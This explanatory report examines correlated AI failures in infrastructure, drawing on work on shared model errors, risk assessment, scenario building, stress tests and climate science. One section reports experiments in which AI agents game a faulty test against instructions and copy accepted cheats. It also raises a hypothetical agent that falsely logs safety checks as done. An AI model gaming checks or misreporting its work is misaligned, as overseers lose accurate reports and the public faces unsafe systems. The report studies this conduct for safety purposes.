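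The study measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random guessing among three wrong options. On the larger leaderboard, agreement averaged 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One pair, sold by Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public link between the two. A register of AI suppliers would list them as separate, so a concentration index based on that register would be too low.

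The 60% is the share of questions both models got wrong on which they gave the same wrong answer. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it can't be used as β in the common-cause model. Suppose two models each make an error in 10% of cases, and give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 0.6%. If they always err on the same cases, both are wrong in 10% and give the same wrong answer in 6%.

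Mistakes in the answer key could also exaggerate the result. Where the key is wrong, good models will all choose the right answer, and the analysis will count this as a shared error. That might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but probably not all of it, since the CV ratings showed the same pattern without a multiple-choice key. The experiment is good evidence that different brands offer less variety than buyers assume, but it did not test grid tools and so cannot show how often two of them would recommend the same unsafe action.

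One popular safeguard is to have a second AI model check the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade another's answers, the grader overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A water company that used one language model to review another's chemical doses would have the same problem, and would do better to check the doses against a laboratory test.

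### The theory of monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of the theory concerns hiring. Kim and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Raghavan showed monoculture can harm the firms that share an algorithm, and that others worry one person could be rejected for every job if every employer uses the same software.

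Kim and colleagues simulated that second problem with firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have been rejected by all of them. In the simulation, around 20% were, even though the firms used a variety of models.

The theory is useful for infrastructure because it shows how sensible individual choices can create a shared risk. If ten utilities all choose the most accurate forecasting model available, their average error falls, but the chance that all ten are wrong at the same time rises. Each utility bears only part of that added risk, so none has much reason to choose a slightly less accurate model for the sake of variety.

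Peng and Garg, also cited by Kim and colleagues, argue that monoculture can benefit job applicants on average, because firms still hire about the same number of people and applicants with several offers can choose the job they like best. That benefit doesn't carry over to a water system, where residents get water from one company and can't choose between suppliers. Sharing a model may still help infrastructure if that model is much better than the rest, since using it everywhere may prevent more small failures than it adds large ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much worse a region-wide failure is than ten separate ones.

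### Can one agent's misconduct spread to others?

The common-cause models treat operators' systems as passive components that never learn from one another, but AI agents that share a log or a message board can. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether such agents copy each other's cheating.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to write code that tricked the test, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

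In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. They may have learned how to cheat from the example, regardless of its label.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the recent work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the honest planted agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at about 12%.

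A contagion model based on these results would need a separate infection rate for each AI model, because the rates vary too much for a single number to be useful. Adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% in another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The 256-agent networks all ran on a single OpenAI model, so they don't show how cheating would spread through a mixture of models.

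The tasks were all programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. All 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules when they moved on to a second problem, but cheating carried over in a smaller experiment. There, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

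Similar behaviour has occurred outside these experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that found a message board where others had shared ways to cheat, after which cheating seems to have spread through the group. The strength of the board's influence is "not yet clear". The agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mostly have encouraged an existing tendency.

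For an infrastructure operator, the closest parallel would be a group of agents that screen maintenance requests and record their work in a shared log. If one agent marked a safety check as complete without doing it, and the software accepted the entry, others could start doing the same. This could happen without a supplier update or a broken cable, and every agent would appear to be working normally. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed tests the agents can't see. The experiments also support acting early. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record already showed as accepted.

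### Estimating risk when failure data are missing

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of a particular accident. Engineers list the sequence of things that would have to go wrong, estimate the chance of each and multiply those chances together. They have used the method since the Apollo space programme and now rely on it in nuclear power.

Estimating how an AI failure could spread depends on finding which safeguards rely on the same AI. For the water company whose AI recommended too little chlorine during a storm, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance each year that the AI recommends a dangerous dose, a 1 in 10 chance that the worker on duty accepts it, and a 1 in 100 chance that the chlorine alarm then fails. Unsafe water would reach customers about once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm takes its limits from the same AI model, the bad recommendation may also disable the alarm.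 In the worst case, the alarm gives no protection and the risk rises to 1 in 100 each year.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why traditional probabilistic risk assessment works badly for advanced AI. An engineer can divide a power system into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails and combine the rates. A neural network has no such parts. Its behaviour can change with each release, and it can fail in ways that no one included in the analysis.

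In their version, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, and trace how each could lead to harm. Assessors then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Broad probability bands reflect uncertainty better than a figure such as 3.7%, but the uncertainty grows quickly along a chain of steps. If an assessor can estimate the probability of each of three steps only to within a tenfold range, the final answer can vary by a factor of 1,000, for example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million. A regulator couldn't set a safety limit from a range that wide, but it could still use the written assumptions, which another engineer can check. If one assumption is "the alarm does not depend on the AI model", finding that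 it is false would be more useful than a better estimate of any of the three probabilities.

Wisakanto and colleagues' objections to the traditional method also apply less to much of the AI now running physical equipment. The models that set doses at the Hwaseong water plant, for example, do one narrow job. If K-water tests each version before using it, an engineer could measure that version's error rate on past data and include the rate in an ordinary assessment. A general-purpose agent with access to a control room's software would be much harder to assess this way.

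### How to get better numbers

Each model needs a different measurement, and the data that exist today mostly come from somewhere other than AI in infrastructure.

| Quantity | Best current source | What would measure it for AI in infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures with a common cause | Reports of failures at nuclear plants | AI suppliers' fault records, matched to the operators affected |
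| Dependence coefficient | National economic accounts | Drills with the AI switched off |
| Links between operators and suppliers | Partial registers, mostly in finance | A list of each operator's model, version and cloud region |
| Chance that two models make the same mistake | Exam questions and CVs | Several models' answers to the same past storms and equipment faults |
| Chance that one agent copies another's violation | Programming tasks | Trials in a simulated control room with a shared log |

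Outage records could provide a first estimate of how often AI suppliers fail at the same time, but not of how often their models give the same bad advice.

Testing several models on the same past events would probably be the cheapest of these measurements. A regulator could take 200 difficult days from the records of a few grid companies, give the same data to each vendor's tool and have experienced dispatchers assess the recommendations. If two tools each gave unsafe advice on ten of the days and their failures were independent, they would overlap on about half a day on average (10 × 10 ÷ 200). Six shared days would be strong evidence that buying both tools gives a region little protection. The difficult days would not represent an ordinary year, and the vendors would have to repeat the test after every major update, but the regulator would have a measured overlap for tools that operators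 use.

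## Scenarios of growing dependence

A scenario is a consistent description of a possible future, which analysts use to explore consequences rather than to make a forecast. A model of a single failure takes as given how many operators share a supplier and how much service each would lose without it. A scenario covering ten years must describe how both change.

In scenarios for AI in infrastructure, AI use, vendor concentration and fallback capacity have to change together because they affect one another. As a grid company gives more dispatch decisions to AI, its dispatchers get less practice, and it may stop replacing those who retire. If one vendor's tool is clearly the best, other companies buy it too, so a failure of that tool would affect more of them at once. These effects aren't inevitable, since a company could triple its use of AI and still hold a drill every month. But an analyst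 who raises AI use from 20% to 60% and leaves fallback capacity at today's level is assuming that employers will keep paying for skills their staff seldom use.

### Asking experts

Hardly anyone has measured how fallback changes over time, so a scenario usually has to start from expert judgements. The Delphi method collects these judgements in rounds. Each expert answers the same question privately and gives reasons. An organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers. After two or three rounds, the organiser reports the median and spread.

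Suppose five experts estimate what share of normal output a region's water plants could maintain for three days without AI in 2036. They answer 85%, 80%, 75%, 40% and 30%, a median of 75%. The two pessimists explain that the plants have stopped hiring laboratory staff. The others hadn't known this, and in the second round the five answers are 70%, 65%, 60%, 40% and 35%. The remaining spread, from 35% to 70%, is at least as useful to a planner as the new median of 60%.

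Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, describe problems that expert panels often have. Organisers pick small groups, a majority or one dominant person can settle the outcome, and records seldom include dissent. The Delphi method's anonymity limits the influence of a dominant person but doesn't fix how experts are chosen. It also can't make up for missing evidence. No operator appears to have published a test with only the AI switched off, so experts could agree closely even if they were all guessing.

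### Checking that the assumptions fit together

Cross-impact analysis tests whether a set of assumptions could plausibly hold at the same time. In the version that Ross and Ross use, cross-impact balance, experts choose the factors that matter and give each a few possible states, such as low, medium and high. They then score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, from −3 to +3. For any combination of states:

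*score of a state = sum of the influences on it from the assumed states of all the other factors*

The combination is consistent if every factor's assumed state scores at least as high as the alternatives for that factor. In this invented example, a panel has scored three influences on fallback:

| Assumed state | Effect on strong fallback | Effect on weak fallback |
|---|---|---|
| High AI use | −1 | +1 |
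| Few suppliers | −1 | +1 |
| No drills | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | +3 |

A scenario that combined these three states with strong fallback would be inconsistent, because weak fallback scores higher. If the law required yearly drills, and the panel scored their effect as +3 for strong fallback and −3 for weak, the totals would become +1 for strong and −1 for weak, so strong fallback would fit. A full analysis would run the same check on every other factor.

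The scoring work grows quickly as factors are added. Ross and Ross applied the method to Germany's energy transition to 2050, using 15 factors with three states each. This gives about 14.3 million possible combinations and requires 1,890 separate scores in the matrix. They had a single language model play a panel of five experts, who debated each item and recorded a confidence level for each score. They then ran a simulation many times with slightly different scores, varying those with the lowest confidence most. A scenario that stays consistent in most of the runs does not depend on the exact scores.

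Readers can trace any score to the argument behind it in the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words. This makes the judgements easier to check, but not more likely to be right. One model played all five experts, so their disagreements may be narrower than those among five people with different careers. The panel's five specialisms covered the grid and energy markets, but not AI in control rooms.

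Ross and Ross also acknowledge that their method searches for states a system settles into and does not model sudden breaks in how the system works. This is a serious limitation for infrastructure, because in simple network models slightly more initial damage can turn partial damage into total collapse.

### Calculating change year by year

System dynamics replaces the scores with quantities that grow or shrink over time. The analyst picks the quantities, writes an equation for what increases and decreases each one, and calculates the results one time step at a time.

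Suppose a region has 100 operators who can set chemical doses by hand, and it trains ten more each year. Every year some retire or get out of practice, and the percentage lost is half the percentage of the work that AI does. When AI does 20% of the work, the region loses ten operators a year and gains ten, so the number stays at 100. If AI's share jumps to 60%, the region loses 30% of its operators each year. The number falls to 80 after one year, 66 after two and 45 after five, and eventually settles at about 33.

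In this example, most of the decline comes after AI use has stopped rising. An annual survey would show use steady at 60%, so a reader could easily conclude that dependence had stopped growing too. If managers respond to the shortage of skilled people by giving more work to AI, the remaining staff get even less practice, and the decline could speed up.

The weak point of this scenario is the "half", which is an invented figure. The Polish colonoscopy study raises the possibility that skills fade within months, but it doesn't show how fast they fade at water plants. Repeated drills at the same plants could provide that rate.

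### Undheim's scenarios to 2075

An early attempt to put numbers on scenarios that include AI covers the whole world economy. Undheim and a co-author (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, wrote five stories of disaster between 2025 and 2075: a technology boom that ends in collapse, a climate catastrophe, runaway AI, an escape of synthetic organisms, and a world war. They then turned the stories into curves:

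1. They chose 19 indicators with 10 to 50 years of past data, grouped under science and technology, social dynamics, ecology, health, the economy and governance.
2. They extended each past trend to 2075.
3. They changed the growth rates to match the events in each story. A "high" impact meant a 50% change in an indicator's annual growth rate, a "medium" impact 30% and a "low" one up to 10%.
4. They combined the indicators into an index for each group, giving more weight to those they considered more important.
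5. To model disasters that compound one another, they made growth negative, allowed little recovery, and multiplied the damage by 1.1 to 1.3 when everything went wrong at once.

In the third step, the researchers decide whether an event counts as "medium" or "high", and this choice has a large effect on the result. An economy growing at 3% a year is 81% larger after 20 years. A "medium" cut in the growth rate would leave it about 16% smaller than that, and a "high" cut about 25% smaller.

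In the modelled scenarios, the world recovers from any single catastrophe within about 25 years, but it doesn't recover by 2075 when several strike close together around mid-century. The first finding follows largely from modelling recovery on the Great Depression, with the worst effects lasting five to seven years. The second follows from allowing little recovery in the combined cases.

The number of disasters needed for severe effects also depends on whether the model assumes that disasters make one another worse. When it simply added the damage from two disasters together, five to seven disasters were needed. When disasters made one another worse, the paper's conclusion gives the number as two or more, but its abstract gives three to five. Undheim and the co-author describe the exercise as a set of if-then conditions and acknowledge that they modelled only the effects on economic growth.

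The narrative scenarios contain more about infrastructure than the quantitative projections do. In the scenario that combines runaway AI with climate disaster, chaos spares only a few places, mostly those whose processes are still largely non-digital. This describes fallback, but there is no separate curve for it. The researchers had hoped to use more than 60 indicators, including one for the automation of work, but dropped most of them because data were poor or the indicators overlapped. They also decided against a system dynamics model, mainly because its results would be hard to interpret.

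### A newer attempt with equations

In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) chose the subjects of their scenarios from published research. They searched an academic database for papers on AI and its future, used software to sort the results into six topics, and rated each topic for impact and uncertainty. Education, renewable energy and financial technology rated highest on both. They used these topics to write four scenarios: an optimistic future, technological stagnation, a focus on sustainability, and an economic downturn.

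Their equations calculate economic growth, social well-being and technological progress from two inputs, the level of AI and digital education and the level of renewable energy. Finance has dropped out by this stage. The economic equation is an S-shaped curve:

*growth index in year t = (starting value + αA + βR) ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))*

Here A is AI and digital education, R is renewable energy, and α and β set how much each contributes. If A and R stay fixed, the curve can only rise towards a ceiling, apart from random noise. The economy would therefore grow even in the downturn scenario, but to a lower level.

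The equations have no term for how many operators share a supplier or what they could do without AI. An AI-run grid with no trained dispatchers would get the same score as one with a fully staffed control room. Choosing topics from published papers also favours well-studied subjects, and few researchers have written about fallback.

### Stress tests in finance

Financial authorities come closest to having a working practice for such scenarios. In a stress test, an authority applies a severe but plausible shock and measures the loss. A system-wide test also covers how firms react to one another. Each firm works out its losses and says what it would do, and the authority checks whether those plans could all work at once.

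In the first British test of this kind, described in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), investors under pressure pulled cash out of funds, which then had to sell assets. Banks, worried about being repaid, shortened loans against government bonds, demanded more collateral and became more selective about borrowers. Each reaction was sensible for the individual firm, but together they made cash harder to find when everyone needed it.

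Ten water companies that all planned to call the same contractor would have a similar problem, and asking each one separately whether it had a plan would not reveal it.

Results also go out of date. Since that first test, hedge funds have gone from net lenders of cash in this market to net borrowers. If a market can change that much in a few years, a stress test of AI dependence would need to be repeated regularly.

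Authorities are now adding technology shocks to their tests. In an August 2026 letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, urged financial firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption. According to Martin, Bailey also said that "highly concentrated third-party service providers" had raised the danger and stressed the importance of being able to rebuild critical systems from blank machines. In October, G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*).

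Britain has the most detailed plans:

| Exercise | Shock | When |
|---|---|---|
| Industry simulation | Disruption at a global cloud provider | October 2026 |
| Exercise for financial authorities | Several incidents at once involving frontier AI | December 2026 |
| Bank of England's cyber and operational stress test | Disruption related to frontier AI | 2027 |
| Current system-wide test | Deep recession in which AI companies' valuations fall | Due to end in 2027 |
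| Next system-wide test | Undecided; turmoil caused by AI is one option | Not set |

The first three entries in the table come from Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) and the last two from Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). The table mixes very different dangers. A fall in AI companies' share prices could hurt pension funds while every AI service kept running. Most of the frontier-AI exercises concern attackers who use AI to break into banks, and such attacks can hit a bank that uses no AI itself. Britain's National Risk Register, a government list of severe threats, has a similar emphasis on attacks. Martin describes its worst case for finance as an attack that overwrites data and takes years to repair.

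The cloud simulation is closer to a test of dependence because it removes something firms rely on. The Bank's July report, as summarised by the trade body UK Finance (2026), describes a similar possibility, in which a common provider shuts down a shared service as a precaution and many firms could lose it at once. The report lists telecoms, energy and frontier AI developers among the important outside suppliers.

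Another danger is that trading models react alike. MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system* reports that the Bank told members of Parliament it was working with other central banks to test for such herding. A grid regulator could use a similar test for batteries that follow the same price signals.

These exercises apply a shock to firms as they are now. To create a scenario of growing dependence, the authority would apply the same shock again to an assumed future version of each firm, with more AI, fewer suppliers and fewer people who remember the manual procedure.

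### Two paths with the same AI use

A small calculation, using only invented inputs, shows how this could work for a water system. The system normally produces 10 million litres an hour and has 50 million litres in its tanks. AI use rises steadily from 20% to 60% of dosing decisions over ten years. On path A, the company keeps training its staff, and fallback can always cover 90% of the AI's work. On path B, that share falls steadily from 90% to 40%.

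The AI then fails for 72 hours, during which the system would normally produce 720 million litres. The share of production lost is AI use multiplied by the share that fallback can't cover.

| Year | AI use, both paths | Cover, path A | Cover, path B | Shortfall, path A (million litres) | Shortfall, path B (million litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 90% | 90% | 14 | 14 |
| 2 | 28% | 90% | 80% | 20 | 40 |
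| 5 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 29 | 101 |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 40% | 43 | 259 |

At the start, the outage reduces production by 2% on either path. After ten years, it reduces production by 6% on path A and 36% on path B. AI use triples on both paths, which triples the loss on path A. On path B, the uncovered share also grows sixfold, from 10% to 60%, so the loss is 18 times as large as at the start.

The tanks cover the whole shortfall on path A, even in year ten. On path B they would be empty after about 14 hours, with more than two days of the outage left.

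Neither a survey of AI use nor a register of suppliers would distinguish the two paths in any year. Even a real outage might not reveal the difference early on. In year two, the shortfall on path B is twice that on path A, but the tanks cover both, so customers would notice nothing.

A drill would show the difference. Suppose observers in year two give staff 200 dosing decisions that the AI would normally make. On path A, staff would handle about 180 correctly and in time, and on path B about 160. If the decisions were independent, a gap of 20 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. In practice, one tired crew could get many decisions wrong, so the company should test several crews. The number of people who have run a shift by hand in the past year might give an even earlier warning, because it can fall before performance does.

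A region's loss depends on concentration, meaning how many of its systems use the same model. Suppose a region has ten systems of this size, all on path B. If three of them used the failed model, the region would lose about 11% of its production in year ten (36% × 3 ÷ 10). If all ten used it, the region would lose 36%, and possibly more if they were counting on the same spare staff.

The calculation, like the formula it uses, leaves out staff exhaustion and AI that keeps running but gives wrong doses, either of which would make the result worse.

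### False precision

A sceptic could fairly object that 36% is an invented number, even though a formula produced it. It looks like a measurement, and people will quote it without saying that it is invented. It also varies widely with its inputs, since AI use of 40% to 80% in year ten and cover of 20% to 60% would give a loss of between 16% and 64%. On this view, a planner would do better to write that dependence may grow and skills may weaken.

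But that sentence is compatible with both paths, and no drill result could contradict it. Path B includes a definite claim about year two, which a company can check with drills that take a few shifts. Using numbers also makes assumptions easier to criticize. Readers can object to Undheim's treatment of recovery because it is stated in the paper, whereas a purely verbal scenario could contain the same assumption unnoticed.

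At the end of path A, a ten-point fall in cover would raise the loss by six percentage points, while a ten-point rise in AI use would raise it by only one. A company on that path should therefore reduce its uncertainty about cover first, by paying for a drill before another survey of AI use. This conclusion holds across a wide range of invented inputs, but the 36% figure does not.

The reply is strong for scenarios whose inputs analysts can measure within a year or two. It is much weaker for curves that run to 2075, because decades may pass before anyone can tell whether the assumptions were good. For the shorter scenarios, analysts can limit the false precision by publishing the range instead of a single figure and stating in advance what would count against the scenario. For example, they could commit to abandoning path B if staff still covered more than 85% of the AI's work in year two.

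## How climate science observes change and builds scenarios

Climate projections run to 2100, so nobody can check most of them for decades. They still deserve more trust than most long-range scenarios, because they start from long series of measurements and their models have to reproduce past climate.

### Deciding what to measure

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which is the UN's weather agency, sponsors the Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) with other bodies. GCOS decides what countries and space agencies need to measure and reports on gaps in their measurements.

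The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) lists 55 Essential Climate Variables, including sea level, soil moisture and greenhouse gases. According to GCOS's *About Essential Climate Variables*, each variable must be critical for describing the climate system, observable worldwide with proven methods, and affordable to measure.

The list changes slowly. Supporters of a new variable submit a proposal for evaluation, and the steering committee makes the final decision, according to Thorne, the programme's deputy chair. A team began reviewing the whole list in 2024, and GCOS expects the revised version to take effect in 2028, according to its *ECV Rationalization*.

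Each variable comes with numerical requirements at three levels. The threshold is the minimum for data to be useful, the goal is the point beyond which improvement is unnecessary, and the breakthrough level lies between them. GCOS (2022) set these values for the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO2), in parts per million (ppm):

| Requirement | Threshold | Breakthrough | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (two standard deviations) | 0.5 ppm | 0.2 ppm | 0.1 ppm |
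| Stability (change in bias per decade) | 0.3 ppm | 0.1 ppm | 0.1 ppm |
| Frequency | Weekly | Daily | Hourly |
| Delay before data are available | 180 days | 30 days | 1 day |
| Horizontal resolution | 2,000 km | 500 km | 100 km |

Stability matters most for detecting change. An instrument that always reads 0.4 ppm too high still gives the right trend, but one whose error grows by 0.4 ppm a year adds a false rise of 4 ppm per decade.

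The thresholds are less scientific than they look. The notes in the requirements give "expert judgement" as the basis for the 0.5 ppm figure. GCOS set the figure without proof that it was the right number, but it stated the source and can revise it.

### What an unbroken record buys

In the 1950s scientists were unsure how much CO2 the air contained, because readings varied from place to place. *Counting his years in CO2* (Viste, 2026) describes how Charles David Keeling set up equipment at an observatory on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, 3,394 metres above sea level and far from local sources of pollution.

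The Mauna Loa record of atmospheric CO2 began in 1958 at about 315 ppm and has passed 420 ppm. CO2 there also rises and falls by about 6 ppm every year as plants in the northern hemisphere grow and decay. The underlying rise in the early 1960s was less than 1 ppm a year, so someone who measured only from May to September would have concluded that CO2 was falling.

Several complete years of data were enough to separate the trend from the seasonal cycle. Decades of data showed that the rise was speeding up, to more than 2 ppm a year. The rise averages about 15 ppm per decade over the whole record, so an instrument drifting at the threshold rate of 0.3 ppm per decade would distort the trend by only about 2%.

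Kalau (2026), in *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*, notes several interruptions in the record. Short gaps do little damage if the instruments before and after them share a calibration. The record can also be checked against CO2 measurements that the US agency NOAA has made at the site since 1974, separately from Keeling's institution, Scripps.

Other long records show changes that a single survey could not. UNFCCC's *Research and systematic observation* (2026), a draft text from the COP31 climate talks, reports that glaciers lost less than 100 billion tonnes of ice a year in 1976–1995 and around 390 billion tonnes a year in 2016–2025.

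### Keeping measurements comparable and public

The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS) has ten monitoring principles, which it last updated in 2024. One calls for running new and old instruments side by side before retiring the old ones. If an old thermometer averages 15.0°C over a year and its replacement averages 15.3°C in the same place over the same year, scientists can subtract 0.3°C from the new readings to make them comparable with the old. Without the overlap, they might mistake the change of instrument for warming.

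Another principle is that observers should document a station's location, instruments, procedures and known errors, and treat this metadata with the same care as the readings. A later analyst needs to know, for example, when a car park replaced the grass around a thermometer.

The principles are worded as recommendations, using "should" rather than "shall", and in 2024 a UN climate body only encouraged countries to consider them. GCOS warns that observations made without following them are likely to be much less useful for studying climate.

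Rules on sharing data are firmer. Under the data policy that WMO (2021) adopted, members "shall" provide core data free and without restriction, and "should" provide a wider set of recommended data, to which they may attach conditions. Essential Climate Variables count as core if a country holds them in a digital archive, and the tentative maximum delay for providing them is one year. Governments can still decide under national law how much they release, so the policy depends heavily on reciprocity. Countries have a strong reason to cooperate, since forecasting the weather in France, for example, requires observations from far beyond its borders.

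### Emissions inventories

Measurements on Mauna Loa show how much CO2 is in the air but not which country emitted it. Governments compile national inventories of emissions under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty. Industrialised countries have had to report annually since the 1990s. The Paris Agreement extended regular reporting to its other members, with the first reports due by the end of 2024 and some flexibility for poorer countries.

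They follow common guidelines from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The basic calculation is simple:

*emissions = activity × emission factor*

A country can estimate its CO2 emissions from natural gas by multiplying the amount it burns by the IPCC's default factor of 56.1 tonnes of CO2 per terajoule. Burning 1 million terajoules, for example, emits about 56.1 million tonnes. This is the simplest of three tiers of methods. The second uses country-specific factors, and the third uses detailed models or measurements at individual plants. When a country improves its method, it recalculates earlier years to keep the series comparable, and outside experts review the results.

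Inventories are reliable for CO2 from fuel, because companies meter the fuel they sell, but much less certain for methane leaks and emissions from farm soil. GCOS's variables therefore include both inventory totals and estimates that scientists infer from measurements of gases in the air. A large mismatch between the two shows that at least one is wrong.

Compulsory reporting can also simply stop. The United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its inventory.

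### From population growth to flooded streets

To project future climate, researchers pass numbers along a chain of models:

1. Five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe how population, education, economies and technology might develop. SSP1 is a world that turns towards sustainability, SSP3 is one of rivalry between regions, and SSP5 is one of rapid growth on fossil fuels.
2. Integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and land use, turn each pathway into emissions, with or without climate policies.
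3. Carbon-cycle models work out how much of those emissions stays in the air.
4. Climate models calculate the effects on temperature, rainfall, ice and oceans.
5. Impact models turn these into changes in harvests, river floods or deaths from heat.

Round numbers show how the first steps connect. Suppose 8 billion people have an average income of $15,000, each dollar of income takes 5 megajoules of energy, and each megajoule releases 60 grams of CO2:

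*8 billion × 15,000 × 5 × 60 grams = 36 billion tonnes of CO2 a year*

Adding 1 ppm of CO2 to the atmosphere takes about 7.8 billion tonnes. If oceans and plants absorb half the emissions, the concentration rises by about 2.3 ppm a year.

A standard approximation gives the extra heating, or radiative forcing, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface:

*forcing = 5.35 × ln(concentration ÷ pre-industrial concentration)*

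Doubling CO2 from its pre-industrial 280 ppm to 560 ppm adds about 3.7 watts per square metre. The IPCC's best estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. How much warming the added energy causes is one of the largest uncertainties in climate projections.

A name such as SSP2-4.5 combines a pathway with the approximate forcing in 2100. The IPCC's 2021 report gave these results for 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900:

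| Scenario | Best estimate of warming | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 1.4°C | 1.0–1.8°C |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.6°C | 2.8–4.6°C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

### Why many models run the same inputs

In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), climate modelling groups run the same experiments with the same inputs and publish the output in a common format. If one group projects 2°C of warming and another projects 4°C in the same experiment, the difference comes from their models, not from their assumptions about coal. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) started the project in 1995, and around 50 groups took part in its sixth phase.

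One of the experiments simulates the climate since 1850, using the actual record of greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions. Scientists compare the results with observations, because there is little reason to trust the projections of a model that can't reproduce past warming.

Agreement between climate models is weaker evidence than it appears, because many share code or ideas and can therefore share errors. AI models from different companies also share errors. The average of the climate models isn't always the best estimate either. Several models in the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6) simulated implausibly fast warming in response to CO2, so the IPCC didn't treat every model as equally credible. It combined the simulations with observed warming and other evidence.

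The seventh phase, CMIP7, is under way, with a fast track of priority experiments for the next IPCC assessment. CMIP7 has seven main scenarios: high, high-to-low, medium, medium-to-low, low, very low and low-to-negative. None has emissions as high as the earlier SSP5-8.5. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren and colleagues consider such emissions implausible now that renewable energy is cheap and many countries have climate policies. CMIP7 also encourages groups to run their models with CO2 emissions instead of fixed concentrations, so the results will include more of the uncertainty about how much CO2 stays in the air.

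### How the IPCC expresses doubt

Since 2010 the IPCC has given all its authors the same guidance on describing uncertainty. Confidence is a judgement in words, from very low to very high. It depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and on how far that evidence agrees. Likelihood is a probability, which authors use when they can justify a number:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
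| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A fixed vocabulary lets readers follow a finding from one report to the next. In 2001 the IPCC judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007, and in 2013 it judged human influence extremely likely (at least 95%) to be the main cause. In 2021 it called the human contribution to warming unequivocal.

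Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found that members of the public tended to read "very likely" as a much lower probability than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical probability beside the phrase helps readers interpret it as intended.

The likelihoods are also conditional on the emissions scenario. If emissions follow SSP2-4.5, warming is very likely to be between 2.1 and 3.5°C, but the IPCC gives no probability for that scenario.

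### The dispute over high emissions

The lack of an assigned probability has led to a long-running argument about climate scenarios. Many impact studies used SSP5-8.5 or its predecessor, RCP8.5, and described it as "business as usual". Hausfather and Peters (2020) objected that the scenario would require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. A city that treated it as the expected future could spend far too much on flood walls, and readers of the impact studies would get an exaggerated idea of where current policies lead.

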